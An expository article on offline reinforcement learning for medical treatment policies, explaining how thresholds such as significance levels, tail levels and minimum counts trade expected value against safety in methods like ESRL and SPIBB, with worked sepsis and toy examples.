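# Adjustable risk aversion in offline policy learning: how a threshold trades expected value against safety

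## Learning a policy from past records, and the kinds of risk involved

Offline policy learning methods derive a decision rule from past records alone, without trying the rule out. They belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. Many examples come from medicine, because hospitals hold thousands of treatment histories and cannot let an untested algorithm experiment on patients.

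But the records cover some treatments well and others hardly at all. Many methods therefore let the user adjust a threshold for how strong the evidence must be, or how severe the bad outcomes may be, for the new rule to depart from current practice. A strict threshold keeps patients close to care that doctors already know, but it also gives up improvements that the records only partly support.

### A treatment rule for sepsis

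Researchers often test offline policy learning on sepsis, which is organ failure caused by infection. The AI Clinician, a 2018 system that recommended doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), became a template for later work. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt it from 20,090 intensive-care admissions, and their version contains all the usual parts.

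The *state* summarises the patient at one moment as one of 750 clusters, based on vital signs, laboratory values, demographics and earlier treatment. The *action* is the dosing decision for a four-hour interval. Fluid and vasopressor each have five options (none or one of four dose ranges), which makes 25 possible actions. The *reward* is +100 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −100 if not. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, to every state.

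The *value* of a policy π is the total reward that patients would collect under it on average. Most work discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step:

V(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], with actions chosen by π.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give a sense of the scale from a similar group of sepsis patients. About 21% died, and the average history had 13 steps. With γ = 0.95, the doctors' own policy had a value of about 30. The value would have been about 50 if nobody had died.

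The doctors' policy is the *baseline policy*, which some papers call the behaviour policy. It represents current practice, it produced the records, and it is the fallback where evidence is weak. A *departure* is a decision where the learned policy acts differently from the baseline.

Nobody can run the new policy on patients and average the results, so its value has to be estimated from records produced under the baseline policy, which is called *off-policy evaluation*. One basic method, importance sampling, weights each patient's history by the probability of its sequence of actions under the new policy divided by the probability under the baseline policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) explains that this estimate is right on average, provided that the baseline policy has some chance of taking every action the new one would take. But the weight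 is the product of the ratios at each step. If doctors had chosen evenly between two treatments at each of 20 steps, a new policy that always picks a single treatment would match only about one history in a million, and all the others would get a weight of zero.

In the sepsis data, Gottesman and colleagues found that the simplest estimators of this type gave values spread over a range many orders of magnitude wider than ±100, the limits for any true value. Estimates from a fitted model of the disease were steadier, but they put the learned policy at about 70, which would require no deaths and much shorter stays. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, still recommends using several estimators side by side, and treats agreement between them only as a diagnostic because they can share the same faulty assumptions.

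### Why the best-looking action is often a rare one

One source of such optimism is small samples, and Ji and colleagues found a clear example. In one state, where most readings were near normal, doctors most often gave a small amount of fluid and no vasopressor. Of the 161 patients who received this treatment, 148 survived. The learned policy instead recommended 848 ml of fluid plus a vasopressor, which doctors had chosen only six times, because all six of those patients survived.

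The method discarded actions used fewer than five times in a state, but this one had been used six times, so it was kept. Other states were similar. In the 100 states where the recommended action was rarest, doctors had taken it 6.4 times on average, compared with 154.5 times for their usual choice. These states made up 26% of the transitions in the training data.

Small samples produce extreme averages in both directions. A method that picks the highest average passes over those that are too low, so they do little harm, but it picks those that are too high. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) gives an extreme example with 1,000 actions. One action succeeds 99% of the time, and the dataset holds 10,000 trials of it. The other 999 succeed 1% of the time, with one trial each.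 The good action will almost certainly fail at least once, so its average will be just below 100%, while a bad action that succeeds in its only trial will have an average of exactly 100%. The chance that none of the 999 bad actions succeeds is 0.99⁹⁹⁹, or about 4 in 100,000. The method will therefore pick a nearly useless action almost every time, even though the dataset contains overwhelming evidence for the good one.

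They also prove a general bound. Write f for the true value of an option, f̂ for its estimate, x* for the truly best option and x̂ for the one with the highest estimate. Then

f(x*) − f(x̂) ≤ min over x of { [f(x*) − f(x)] + [f(x) − f̂(x)] } + max over x of { f̂(x) − f(x) }.

The first part is small if at least one good option is not seriously underestimated. The second is small only if no option is much overestimated, which is far harder to meet when there are more possible policies than patients.

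The problem is worse when decisions are made in sequence. A common method, fitted Q-iteration, estimates the value of an action as the immediate reward plus the highest estimated value available in the next state. An overestimate late in the treatment therefore raises the estimates for earlier steps. In online learning, such errors tend to correct themselves because the system tries the overrated action, gets worse results than estimated, and lowers the estimate. With a fixed dataset, the system can't test the action, so nothing brings the estimate down. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes experiments from 2019 in which standard algorithms trained on a fixed dataset did worse than the mediocre policy that had generated the data, and the gap widened as the dataset grew.

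The remedy that followed, which recent surveys present as standard, is called pessimism. It subtracts from each estimate a penalty that is large where records are few, then picks the action with the best *penalised* estimate. In the example with 1,000 actions, this recovers the right choice. The drawback, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states, is that the policy avoids poorly covered actions even when their true value is high. A count threshold is a cruder version of the same idea. Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026) tried minimum counts of 5, 10 and 15 in *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data*, using the records of 78 critically ill children on life support.

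No such penalty removes errors caused by confounding. When Gottesman and colleagues trained a standard algorithm on their sepsis data, it tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died anyway, so a rarely tried alternative looked better. This is partly because so few of them received minimal treatment, a problem that a threshold can catch. But confounding can also contribute. Doctors treat patients according to how ill they are, and if the state leaves out some of what the doctors saw, deaths caused by the illness can appear to be caused by the treatment. Adding more records of the same kind makes the estimate look more certain without correcting the error. Zhao says plainly that conservative algorithms cannot fix this, and that conservatism does not guarantee clinical safety.

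### Doubt about the treatment, and luck between patients

Suppose long use has shown that a treatment saves 70% of patients. A new treatment has saved 8 of the 10 patients who received it. Should a hospital switch?

A uniform prior treats every survival rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. With this prior, after 8 survivals and 2 deaths, the new treatment's true survival rate has a beta distribution with parameters 9 and 3. The mean is 9/12 = 0.75, above the baseline's 0.70, so expected survival alone favors the new treatment. But there is still a probability of about 0.31 that the true rate is 70% or lower. This is the *null probability*, the probability given the data that the proposed action is no better than the baseline action. In *Expert-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Offline Policy Learning and Evaluation*, Sonabend-W, Lu and colleagues (2020) compare the null probability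 at each decision with a *significance threshold* α, and allow a departure from the baseline only if the null probability is below α.

Now suppose the new treatment saved 80 of 100 patients. The observed rate is the same, but the mean rises slightly to 0.79 and the null probability falls to about 0.014.

| Record of the new treatment | Null probability | α = 0.01 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.20 | α = 0.35 |
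|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 survived | 0.31 | keep old | keep old | keep old | switch |
| 80 of 100 survived | 0.014 | keep old | switch | switch | switch |

With ten patients, only a value of α above 0.31 permits the switch. With a hundred, anything above 0.014 does, including the conventional 0.05.

In the first row, a hospital that keeps the old treatment can expect five fewer survivors in every hundred patients than if it switched. The null probability does not measure how much better or worse the new treatment might be. On average, the new treatment is about 9 percentage points worse if it is worse at all, and between 11 and 12 points better if it is better.

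The same arithmetic rules out the sepsis treatment with six survivors out of six patients, if we assume that survival results directly from that one choice. With a uniform prior on both rates, the treatment's mean survival is 7/8, or 0.875, compared with 0.914 for usual care. The null probability is about 0.54.

*Model uncertainty*, doubt about how the world works, shrinks between the two rows. The standard deviation of the hospital's belief about the survival rate drops from 0.12 to 0.04. *Outcome variability*, the spread of results between patients under one policy, barely changes. Each patient either lives or dies, and the standard deviation of that result is about 0.4 in both rows and would stay near 0.4 after a million patients. The literature often calls the first kind epistemic and the second aleatoric.

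These kinds of risk call for different protection. If a hospital knew that the new treatment's survival rate was exactly 79%, it would have no statistical reason to hesitate, but 21 in every 100 patients would still die.

### What "worst case" can mean

For outcome variability the usual measure is *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR: the mean of the worst fraction q of results. The fraction q is the *tail level*. In the form that Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021) use in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, with the notation adapted,

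CVaR_q(Z) = (1/q) ∫₀^q F⁻¹(u) du,

where Z is the result and F⁻¹(u) is the level at or below which a fraction u of results lie.

For example, suppose the result for each of ten patients is the number of days spent at home in the 90 days after admission. Under treatment A, the results are 0, 20, 60, 70, 75, 80, 80, 85, 85 and 85. Under treatment B, they are 40, 45, 50, 55, 60, 60, 60, 65, 65 and 70.

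| Tail level q, over patients | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (all ten, the ordinary mean) | 64 | 57 |
| 0.5 (the worst five) | 45 | 50 |
| 0.2 (the worst two) | 10 | 42.5 |

A has the higher mean, but B does better on either tail. Lowering q focuses the measure on the worst-off patients and makes the choice more cautious. However, the measure needs graded results. If patients were scored only 1 for survival and 0 for death, CVaR at q = 0.2 would be zero for every treatment under which at least a fifth of patients die, so it could not be used to rank those treatments.

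The formula works on any collection of results, and papers apply it to different kinds. The 2026 study of children on life support adapts a method from *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017). Laroche and colleagues generated a random dataset, trained a policy on it and measured the policy's performance, repeating the process 100,000 times. Their CVaR at 1% is the mean performance over the worst 1,000 *training runs*. A policy can score well on that measure even if a third of its patients die, as long as a third die in every run.

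"Worst case" has at least four meanings in this literature, and a different threshold addresses each.

| Worst … | What varies | Threshold that addresses it | Cautious direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| training datasets | which records happened to be collected | failure probability δ: the allowed probability that a guarantee about the whole policy is false | smaller |
| plausible models | how the treatments really work, given the records in hand | significance threshold α, one decision at a time; δ, for the whole policy | smaller |
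| patients or episodes | luck between cases under one policy | tail level q | smaller |
| states | how well the records cover each kind of patient | count threshold N∧: how often an action must have been seen in a state before the policy may favour it | larger |

The failure probability δ appears twice because it has two meanings. It can be the share of possible datasets from which the method would produce a policy that breaks the guarantee. It can also be the share of plausible worlds, weighted by probability, in which the policy learned from one fixed dataset breaks it. The row on states matters because the average outcome can be good while a small group of patients does badly. The *harm limit* applies alongside all four and is the largest expected loss or rate of harm that the user accepts from a deployed policy. A smaller limit is again more cautious.

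Some methods merge two of the rows. Rigter and colleagues apply CVaR to results that are uncertain both because the model is in doubt and because patients differ, so one tail level guards against both. *One Risk to Rule Them All* (2022) extended this idea to fixed datasets. However, the resulting single number does not separate out the risk that more records would remove. As records accumulate, the exact settings of N∧ and α come to hardly matter, provided doctors sometimes use the treatment in question, because counts pass N∧ and null probabilities move towards 0 or 1. The choice of q remains just as important however many patients there are.

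## Testing each departure from current practice

The null probability in the hospital example compared only two survival rates. In a real treatment history, the value of a dose also depends on what happens over the following hours and days, so the comparison has to include later decisions. Sonabend-W and colleagues extended it to include them in 2020 and called the method Expert-Supervised Reinforcement Learning (ESRL). The experts are the doctors whose decisions are in the records. They play no other part in the training, and the method does not assume that they chose well.

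### From sampled models to a policy

ESRL assumes that every treatment history has the same number of steps τ, that each reward lies between 0 and 1, and that the number of states is finite. It also requires a prior, a probability distribution over possible models of the disease. Each model gives the mean reward and the probability of each next state for every state and action. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the records to produce a posterior, which assigns the most probability to the models that fit the records best.

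The algorithm then runs as follows.

1. Draw K models from the posterior and split them into two halves.
2. For each state and time step, find the baseline action, which is the one doctors chose most often there.
3. Start at the last time step. In each state, find the best action according to each model in the first half. The action that comes out best in the most models is the candidate.
4. In the second half, count the models in which the candidate is no better than the baseline action. Their share estimates the null probability.
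5. If the estimate is below α, adopt the candidate. Otherwise keep the baseline action.
6. Move back one step and repeat, with the later decisions already built into the values.

The hypothesis under test is the paper's equation (1):

H₀: Q_t(s, candidate) ≤ Q_t(s, baseline).

Here Q_t(s, a) is the total reward expected from taking action a in state s at time t and following the ESRL policy from then on. The direction of the test given here matches the paper's equation and algorithm, but the paper's prose sometimes reverses it. For example, the introduction describes a null hypothesis that the alternative is better than the treatment guideline.

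Half of the models select a candidate and the other half test it, because testing it with the models that selected it would bias the result in its favour. But both halves are built from the same patient records, so if six patients who survived by chance make a treatment look good, the error will appear in both halves.

A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Sonabend-W and colleagues suggested comparing credible intervals instead. A credible interval is a range that contains an action's value with a stated probability, and the policy would depart only if the two actions' intervals did not overlap much. The published paper lists this as a possible extension. The test would be stricter than it sounds, because if the two values have independent normal posteriors with the same spread, two 90% intervals that just touch correspond to a null probability of 0.01. Comparing separate intervals also leaves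 out how the two values often rise and fall together, since both actions can lead to the same later states. ESRL's count allows for this because it takes both values from the same sampled model.

ESRL can miss a good option because it tests only one candidate per state. In the earlier hospital example, the usual treatment saves 70% of patients and the new treatment saved 8 out of 10. Suppose long use has shown that a third treatment saves 75%. The new treatment becomes the candidate because the probability that its true rate exceeds 75% is about 0.54. It then fails the test at α = 0.05, because its null probability is 0.31, and the hospital stays with the usual treatment. The third treatment would have passed at any α above zero.

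The printed algorithm also differs from equation (1) in places. Where the test allows a departure from current practice, each model passes back the value of its own best action rather than the candidate's. That value is at least as high, so the values at earlier steps are somewhat too high for the policy that patients will actually receive. At the end, the algorithm adopts the policy of a single sampled model, choosing one that matches the winning choices everywhere or, if none does, the one that matches them most often. With 1,000 states and 10 time steps there are 10,000 choices to match, so some patients could receive an action that was never tested. A user can avoid both problems by using the candidate action in every model once it has passed the test.

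### How many models a small α needs

Suppose K is 500, so that 250 models test each candidate, and one candidate shows no gain in 9 of them. The estimated null probability is 9/250 = 0.036. The policy departs from the baseline action at α = 0.05 but keeps it at α = 0.01.

The estimate has a standard error of √(0.036 × 0.964 / 250), or about 0.012. With the same patient records, a new draw of 250 models could therefore easily give a figure above 0.05 and reverse the decision.

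The example command in the code that Sonabend, Lu and colleagues released draws only 250 models for training, which leaves 125 for the test. The estimated null probability can then change only in steps of 0.008, so at α = 0.01 a candidate passes if at most one model counts against it. A candidate whose true null probability is 0.02, twice the threshold, would pass 28% of the time, and one whose true value is 0.005 would fail 13% of the time.

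Reducing the standard error to a tenth of α takes about 1,900 test models at α = 0.05 and about 9,900 at α = 0.01. Using more models requires only more computing time. This makes the estimate of what the existing records and the prior imply more precise, but adds no evidence about the treatments.

### The ends of the scale

At α = 0, no estimate can fall below the threshold, so ESRL copies the baseline everywhere. This still changes practice slightly, because every patient in a given state gets the most common treatment, whereas the doctors in the records varied their choices.

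At α = 1, the test accepts almost every departure from current practice. Sonabend-W and colleagues describe the result as an offline version of *posterior sampling*, an online method that draws one model, acts as if it were true, and updates the posterior with the outcome. An action with few records has a very uncertain value, so it often has the highest value in some of the sampled models. This helps an online system explore, but with fixed records it only lets poorly tested actions through.

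Between the two ends, the test acts much like the pessimistic penalty described earlier. If the difference in value between candidate and baseline has a normal posterior with mean d and standard deviation σ, the null probability is below α exactly when

d > z σ,

where z is 0 at α = 0.5, 1.28 at α = 0.1, 1.64 at α = 0.05 and 2.33 at α = 0.01. At α = 0.5, any positive expected gain is enough. At α = 0.01, the expected gain has to be more than twice its own uncertainty.

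Another reviewer of Sonabend-W and colleagues' paper made the related objection that many offline methods have a setting that controls how strongly they pull the new policy towards the baseline, and a user could tune that just as carefully as α. Sonabend-W and colleagues replied that α can be interpreted directly as a significance level, so users can set it according to the risk they accept. This is an advantage over a penalty weight in arbitrary units, but only if the posterior probabilities are about right.

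### Does α affect how efficiently the method learns?

The paper claims that ESRL's sample efficiency does not depend on α or on the quality of the baseline policy. The claim rests on a theorem about regret, the total shortfall in value over T patients compared with an ideal policy:

E[Regret(T)] = E[ Σ (V(ideal policy with the same α) − V(learned policy)) ] = O(τ S √(A T log(SAT))).

S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and T is also the number of histories in the records. The O notation omits a constant factor. Dividing the bound by T gives an average shortfall per patient that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T.

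The theorem describes how fast ESRL approaches the ideal policy with the same α, and α determines how good that ideal policy is. The ideal policy is defined using the true best action in every state, but it takes that action only where the null probability is below α. At α = 0 it never does, so the ideal policy and the learned policy both copy the baseline and regret is zero. If the usual treatment saves 50% of patients and another treatment in the records saves 70%, ESRL at α = 0 has zero regret but forgoes 20 survivors in every hundred patients.

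*Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies another way of guarding against model uncertainty, in which the user also sets a level of risk aversion. With enough data, its risk-averse model underestimates the true value on average, by an amount that grows with risk aversion and shrinks as data accumulate.

The bound is also very loose at realistic sample sizes. With the hidden constant set to 1, it allows an average shortfall of about 2,160 per patient for the sepsis data described below, although no patient can collect a total reward above 10. Bringing the bound below 10 would require roughly 760 million histories. A reviewer of Sonabend-W and colleagues' paper noticed that the submitted version left out the sum over patients, which made the bound trivially true because no value can exceed τ. The published version includes the sum, but the bound is still too loose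 to be informative for a dataset of this size.

The claim that the quality of the baseline does not matter has a more serious problem. The proof bounds the error for each action by a term that shrinks as the action appears more often in the records. It adds up these terms using a counting argument from work on online posterior sampling, where counts rise because the system takes the actions it favours. In fixed records the doctors choose the actions, so the count for an action that the new policy favours can stay at zero.

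In a simple example, doctors always give treatment A, which works half the time, and never give treatment B, whose success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The null probability for B is 0.5, so at α = 0.9 the test permits a switch. The ideal policy uses the better treatment and succeeds 62.5% of the time on average: 50% when B is worse, and 75% on average when B is better. A policy learned from the records succeeds half the time on average, whichever treatment it picks. The shortfall of 0.125 per patient never shrinks, so total regret grows faster than the theorem allows. At α = 0.05 the problem disappears, but only because the ideal policy also stays with A.

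Later theory addresses missing coverage directly. *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (2021), which also analyses posterior sampling from fixed records, notes that a learned model can be inaccurate in regions the data do not cover. *On Sample-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) splits a learned policy's shortfall into error on behaviour like that in the data and error from extrapolating beyond it. The ESRL bound has no term for extrapolation.

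### What a test in each state leaves open

If the posterior is right, α does limit how often departures do harm. Suppose ESRL departs at n combinations of state and time step, with null probabilities p₁ to pₙ. The expected number of departures that bring no gain is p₁ + … + pₙ, which is less than αn. With 2,000 departures at α = 0.05, fewer than 100 should be mistakes on average, however many candidates ESRL tested to find them. But the actual number could be far from the average because the errors are linked. If the records make one late state look better than it is, every earlier departure that leads patients towards it may be wrong.

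The limit also doesn't account for how large the harms are. The table shows three possible treatments, with effects measured in survivors per hundred patients.

| Null probability | Gain if better | Loss if worse | Expected change | Decision at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1 | 1 | +0.92 | depart |
| 0.04 | 1 | 50 | −1.04 | depart |
| 0.10 | 20 | 1 | +17.9 | keep baseline |

The test accepts a treatment that increases deaths on average and rejects one that would save about 18 in every hundred patients. A sensible α therefore depends on the size of the possible harms relative to the gains, and this ratio can differ between decisions.

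If every departure is an improvement, working backwards through the time steps shows that the whole policy is at least as good as the baseline. But a patient may go through ten departures, each with a null probability of 0.05. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one departure brings no gain is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The other departures may well make up for it, but testing single decisions cannot show whether they do.

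Sonabend-W and colleagues therefore add a test of whole policies. They draw K models and run both policies in each one. The share of models in which the baseline does better is the null probability for the whole policy. *Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty* (2020) takes a similar approach to choosing among several policies. It estimates a posterior for each policy's value, so the user can rank the policies by any criterion. Neither approach guarantees in advance that the learned policy will beat the baseline, and such a guarantee requires a different kind of method.

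The ESRL version's measure of value mixes model uncertainty with outcome variability, because the printed algorithm simulates only one patient in each sampled model, with a random starting state and one random course of illness. Even with unlimited records, the share would not settle at 0 or 1, because a patient under the worse policy will sometimes do better by luck. The sepsis results seem to show this mixing. Their distributions of value have two peaks, which the paper attributes to one group of patients being easier to treat than the other. That difference would not produce two peaks in a distribution of the average value over all patients. Simulating many patients in each model and averaging their results would fix this flaw.

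All these probabilities depend on the prior. A reviewer of the paper by Sonabend-W and colleagues objected that its theory assumes the true model was drawn from the prior, which nobody can know. They replied in the published version that the prior matters less as data accumulate, so any workable prior will do. That is reasonable for common treatments, but the test is most needed for rare ones. For the sepsis treatment with six survivors out of six, the null probability was about 0.54 with a uniform prior. It falls to about 0.3 with the Jeffreys prior, which is also standard but puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1.

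The prior over next states can have a much larger effect. ESRL uses a Dirichlet prior, which works like imaginary records added to the real ones. Suppose a user adds one imaginary move to each of 1,000 states for every action. The model then predicts that an untried treatment will take a patient to an average state, and the uncertainty in the expected value of the next state is only about 3% of the spread of values between states. An average state would be a great improvement for the sickest patients, so an untried treatment could pass the test at a very small α. If the imaginary records add up to only one per action, the uncertainty rises to 71% of that spread, and the test is far more likely to keep the baseline. Users should therefore check the null probabilities the method gives for actions that never appear in the records.

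The test cannot detect confounding either. If the state leaves out a symptom that doctors reacted to, a harmful treatment can have a null probability near zero.

### Results in a simulated river and in sepsis records

Sonabend-W and colleagues tested ESRL on Riverswim, a standard toy problem in which a swimmer moves between six positions in a river. Swimming left always succeeds, and in the far left position it earns a reward of 0.005. Swimming right often fails, but in the far right position it earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.6. Over an episode of 20 steps, the best policy earns about 2 on average, while a swimmer who stays on the left earns at most 0.1.

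The baseline policy came from an online algorithm trained for 10,000 episodes. To produce records, the researchers followed this policy but replaced a fraction ε of its actions with random ones. They trained ESRL at α = 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, ran each learned policy for 10,000 episodes, and repeated the whole process 50 times. They varied ε with the records kept at 200 episodes in one set of runs, and varied the number of episodes with ε fixed at 0.05 in another.

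ESRL did well across the range of ε. When the baseline took almost no random actions, ESRL did well with the smaller values of α because it almost always imitated the baseline. Plain imitation of the recorded actions also did well throughout. The standard algorithms that estimate values with neural networks mostly lacked the data to learn a good policy.

One example comes from records of 1,000 episodes with ε = 0.2. At one of the middle positions, early in the episode, swimming left had the higher mean value, but that value was very uncertain. An algorithm that compared only the means would have chosen left. ESRL kept the baseline action, swimming right, which was the better choice.

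The experiment supports the idea that caution helps when the baseline is good. It cannot show how much caution hurts when the baseline is bad, because the records came from a well-trained policy in every run. The random actions mixed in do not change this much. With two actions and ε = 0.5, the well-trained policy's action still appears 75% of the time, so it remains the most common action, which is the one ESRL falls back on. The paper's claim that ESRL is robust to the quality of the baseline therefore covers only noise around a good policy.

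The second experiment used 12,991 sepsis histories from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. Each history covered ten four-hour steps. The researchers grouped patients into 1,000 states based on 46 measurements and used the same 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses as the AI Clinician. The reward was a rescaled SOFA score, which measures organ failure, so the results do not directly concern survival. They trained on 80% of the histories and tested on the rest.

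ESRL hardly departed from the doctors' decisions at any of the three values of α, and its estimated value stayed close to theirs. Policies that departed more tended to do clearly worse. Among the other methods, only REM, which combines many value estimates at random, did about as well as ESRL. REM does not test its departures against the baseline, so the comparison does not show that the test caused ESRL's good result.

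Sonabend-W and colleagues conclude that the data do not allow a policy better than the doctors' own, but there were too few records to reveal most improvements. The roughly 10,400 training histories of ten steps average about four records for each combination of state and action. Many combinations have none, since not all 25 actions are available in every state of the MIMIC-III sepsis data, as *Superhuman performance on sepsis MIMIC-III data by distributional reinforcement learning* reported in 2022. In the hospital example, even ten patients were too few to confirm a treatment that appeared to save 80% instead of 70%. The lack of departures is therefore weak evidence that the doctors' care was close to the best possible. For the same reason, the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of α between 0.01 and 0.1.

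The paper examines two hand-picked states. In a rarely seen state, the posterior distributions for the values of the candidate action and the doctors' action overlapped almost completely, so ESRL kept the doctors' action. In a common state, the evidence was strong enough to depart from the doctors' action at all three values of α. The paper suggests that doctors could choose the treatment with fewer side effects when two treatments have nearly the same value. This is a sensible use of the posterior, although overlap in a rare state may only mean that there is too little data to tell which treatment is better.

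### Later methods that switch between two policies

ESRL needs a finite list of states, so the sepsis patients had to be grouped into clusters. Later methods that use uncertainty to switch between policies mostly rely on neural networks, which can handle continuous measurements.

*Some Supervision Required* (Tai, Terry and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to online learning. Its system has access to an existing policy that is better than random, and imitates that policy when its own value estimates are uncertain. It adds the uncertainty to each action's estimated value, then compares the existing policy's action with its own. If the possible improvement, as a fraction of the estimated value, reaches a set threshold, the system imitates. Adding the uncertainty suits online learning, but with fixed records it would favour the actions with the least evidence.

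Neggatu, Houssineau and Montana (2025), in *Evaluation-Time Policy Switching for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, return to fixed records. They train a reinforcement learning policy and an imitation policy separately, and choose between the two only when the system has to act. A group of networks estimates the value of the action that the reinforcement learning policy proposes. The method takes the median estimate and subtracts a penalty:

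penalised value = median − f(σ_D) × σ_Q.

σ_Q is the standard deviation between the networks' estimates, which serves as a measure of model uncertainty. σ_D is the standard deviation of total rewards across the recorded episodes, divided by the maximum reward. The factor f rises towards a fixed maximum as σ_D falls, so the method is more cautious when the recorded episodes all ended similarly. On the benchmarks they tried, switching beat both of the separate policies and competed with the leading offline methods.

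Unlike the null probability, the penalty is in units of reward, and the user has to set two numbers that have no direct meaning as probabilities. Using σ_D is also questionable for medical data. Patients' results vary widely even when they all receive the same treatment, but Neggatu and colleagues treat a wide spread of results as a sign that the records contain varied behaviour. Records from a hospital that follows one strict protocol could therefore have a high σ_D, and the method would reduce its penalty even though the doctors had tried almost no alternatives.

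## Requiring enough observations before departing

A count threshold N∧ depends only on how often doctors took an action in a given state. Unlike a null probability, it doesn't depend on a prior, and unlike a penalty in units of reward, it has a scale that a doctor could check. The best-known method of this kind is safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), which Laroche and colleagues presented in its full form in 2019. "Bootstrapping" means falling back on the baseline policy, not resampling data.

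SPIBB first builds a model of the disease from the records, using the average reward and the observed frequency of each next state. It then looks for the policy with the highest value in that model, but any action with fewer than N∧ observations in a state must keep its probability under the baseline policy. The remaining probability goes to the well-observed action with the highest estimated value. Each change alters the value of earlier decisions, so the method recalculates the values and redistributes the probability until the policy stops changing.

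### One state with four actions

The table adapts an example by Laroche and colleagues. It assumes the records contain 100 visits to the state and N∧ is 25, so actions A and D count as rare.

| Action | Times seen | Estimated value | Baseline policy | SPIBB | Variant that may drop rare actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B | 40 | 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 30 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
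| D | 20 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Estimated value of the policy | | | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

D has the highest estimate, and a method without a threshold would always choose it. SPIBB leaves D's probability at 0.2 because 20 observations are too few. B and C both have enough observations, so SPIBB moves B's probability to C, which has the higher estimate of the two.

The variant in the last column, written Π≤b-SPIBB, may lower the probability of a rare action but may not raise it. It takes away A's 0.1 as well. A rare action that is overrated by chance still cannot gain probability, but one that is underrated because its ten patients happened to do badly can now lose it.

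With N∧ at 15, D would qualify and receive 0.9, for an estimated value of 3.7. With N∧ at 35, only B would qualify, and SPIBB would return the baseline policy unchanged. The policy therefore changes in jumps, as N∧ crosses the counts in the records.

SPIBB also copies the baseline as a set of probabilities. If doctors gave A to one patient in ten in this state, the new policy would give A to one in ten, chosen at random. The doctors may have chosen their patients for reasons that the state doesn't include, and the new policy would not account for those reasons.

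Only the stricter version has a safety proof. The proof groups each well-observed action with any rare baseline actions that follow it before the next free choice, and treats the group as a single unit. Because the baseline policy produced the records, they contain at least N∧ examples of each unit. The model may be badly wrong about a rare action taken alone, but the new policy uses rare actions only in the proportions that the records reflect. The variant changes those proportions, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

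### How large N∧ has to be

Laroche and colleagues start from a result for the case where every action in every state reaches the threshold:

N∧ = [8 Vmax² / (ζ² (1 − γ)²)] × ln(2 · S · A · 2^S / δ).

S is the number of states, A the number of actions, Vmax the largest possible value and ζ the loss the user tolerates. If all counts reach N∧, with probability at least 1 − δ the best policy in the model is at most ζ worse than the baseline policy.

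With 25 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95, Vmax = 1, ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the first factor is 8 / (0.01 × 0.0025) = 320,000, and the logarithm is about 25.6. Their product is about 8.2 million observations of each action in each state, or 820 million in all.

SPIBB's own theorem drops the requirement that every action reach the threshold. In return, the tolerated loss becomes

ζ = [4 Vmax / (1 − γ)] × √( (2 / N∧) ln(2 · S · A · 2^S / δ) ) − estimated gain over the baseline.

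The estimated gain is calculated from the trained policy, so it can't be used to choose N∧ in advance. Without it, the 8 in the first formula becomes 32 (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, *More for Less*, 2023), and the requirement rises to about 33 million observations per state-action pair.

The settings have very different effects on the count. Halving ζ quadruples it. Tightening δ from 0.05 to 0.001 adds only 15%.

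Laroche and colleagues mostly used values of N∧ between 5 and 100 in their experiments. At N∧ = 10, the theorem with the settings above allows a loss of about 181 before subtracting the estimated gain, although no policy can have a value above 1. Their gridworld baseline has a value of 0.4, so no policy there can lose more than 0.4, and the theorem rules out no possible loss until N∧ reaches about 2 million. With fewer than 13 observations of an action, even the underlying bound on the transition probabilities allows every possible distribution of next states.

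Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) did the same calculation in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, for another task with 25 states. They report a requirement of 1,832,114 observations, which matches δ = 0.95, but the formula gives about 2.07 million at their stated δ of 0.05. With either requirement, SPIBB would have returned the baseline policy on any dataset they could use, so they left it out of their test of the guarantees.

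At practical settings, the only effect that still holds is that a larger N∧ makes the policy more cautious. Wienhöft and colleagues acknowledge that the required count is often too large to use, so researchers tune N∧ instead by running the trained policies in the simulated environment itself. A hospital cannot do this with patients, and neither could the 2026 study of children on life support.

Part of the requirement comes from a crude assumption in the proof. The term 2^S comes from assuming that every treatment can lead to any of the S states, but most lead to only a few. Wienhöft and colleagues replace each many-way transition with a chain of two-way steps, in which the patient either moves to the first possible state or goes on to the next step, where the same choice is made for the second state, and so on. The chain gives the same probabilities and policy values, so a guarantee for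 the chain also holds for the original model. The chain is used only in the proof, so SPIBB itself runs unchanged.

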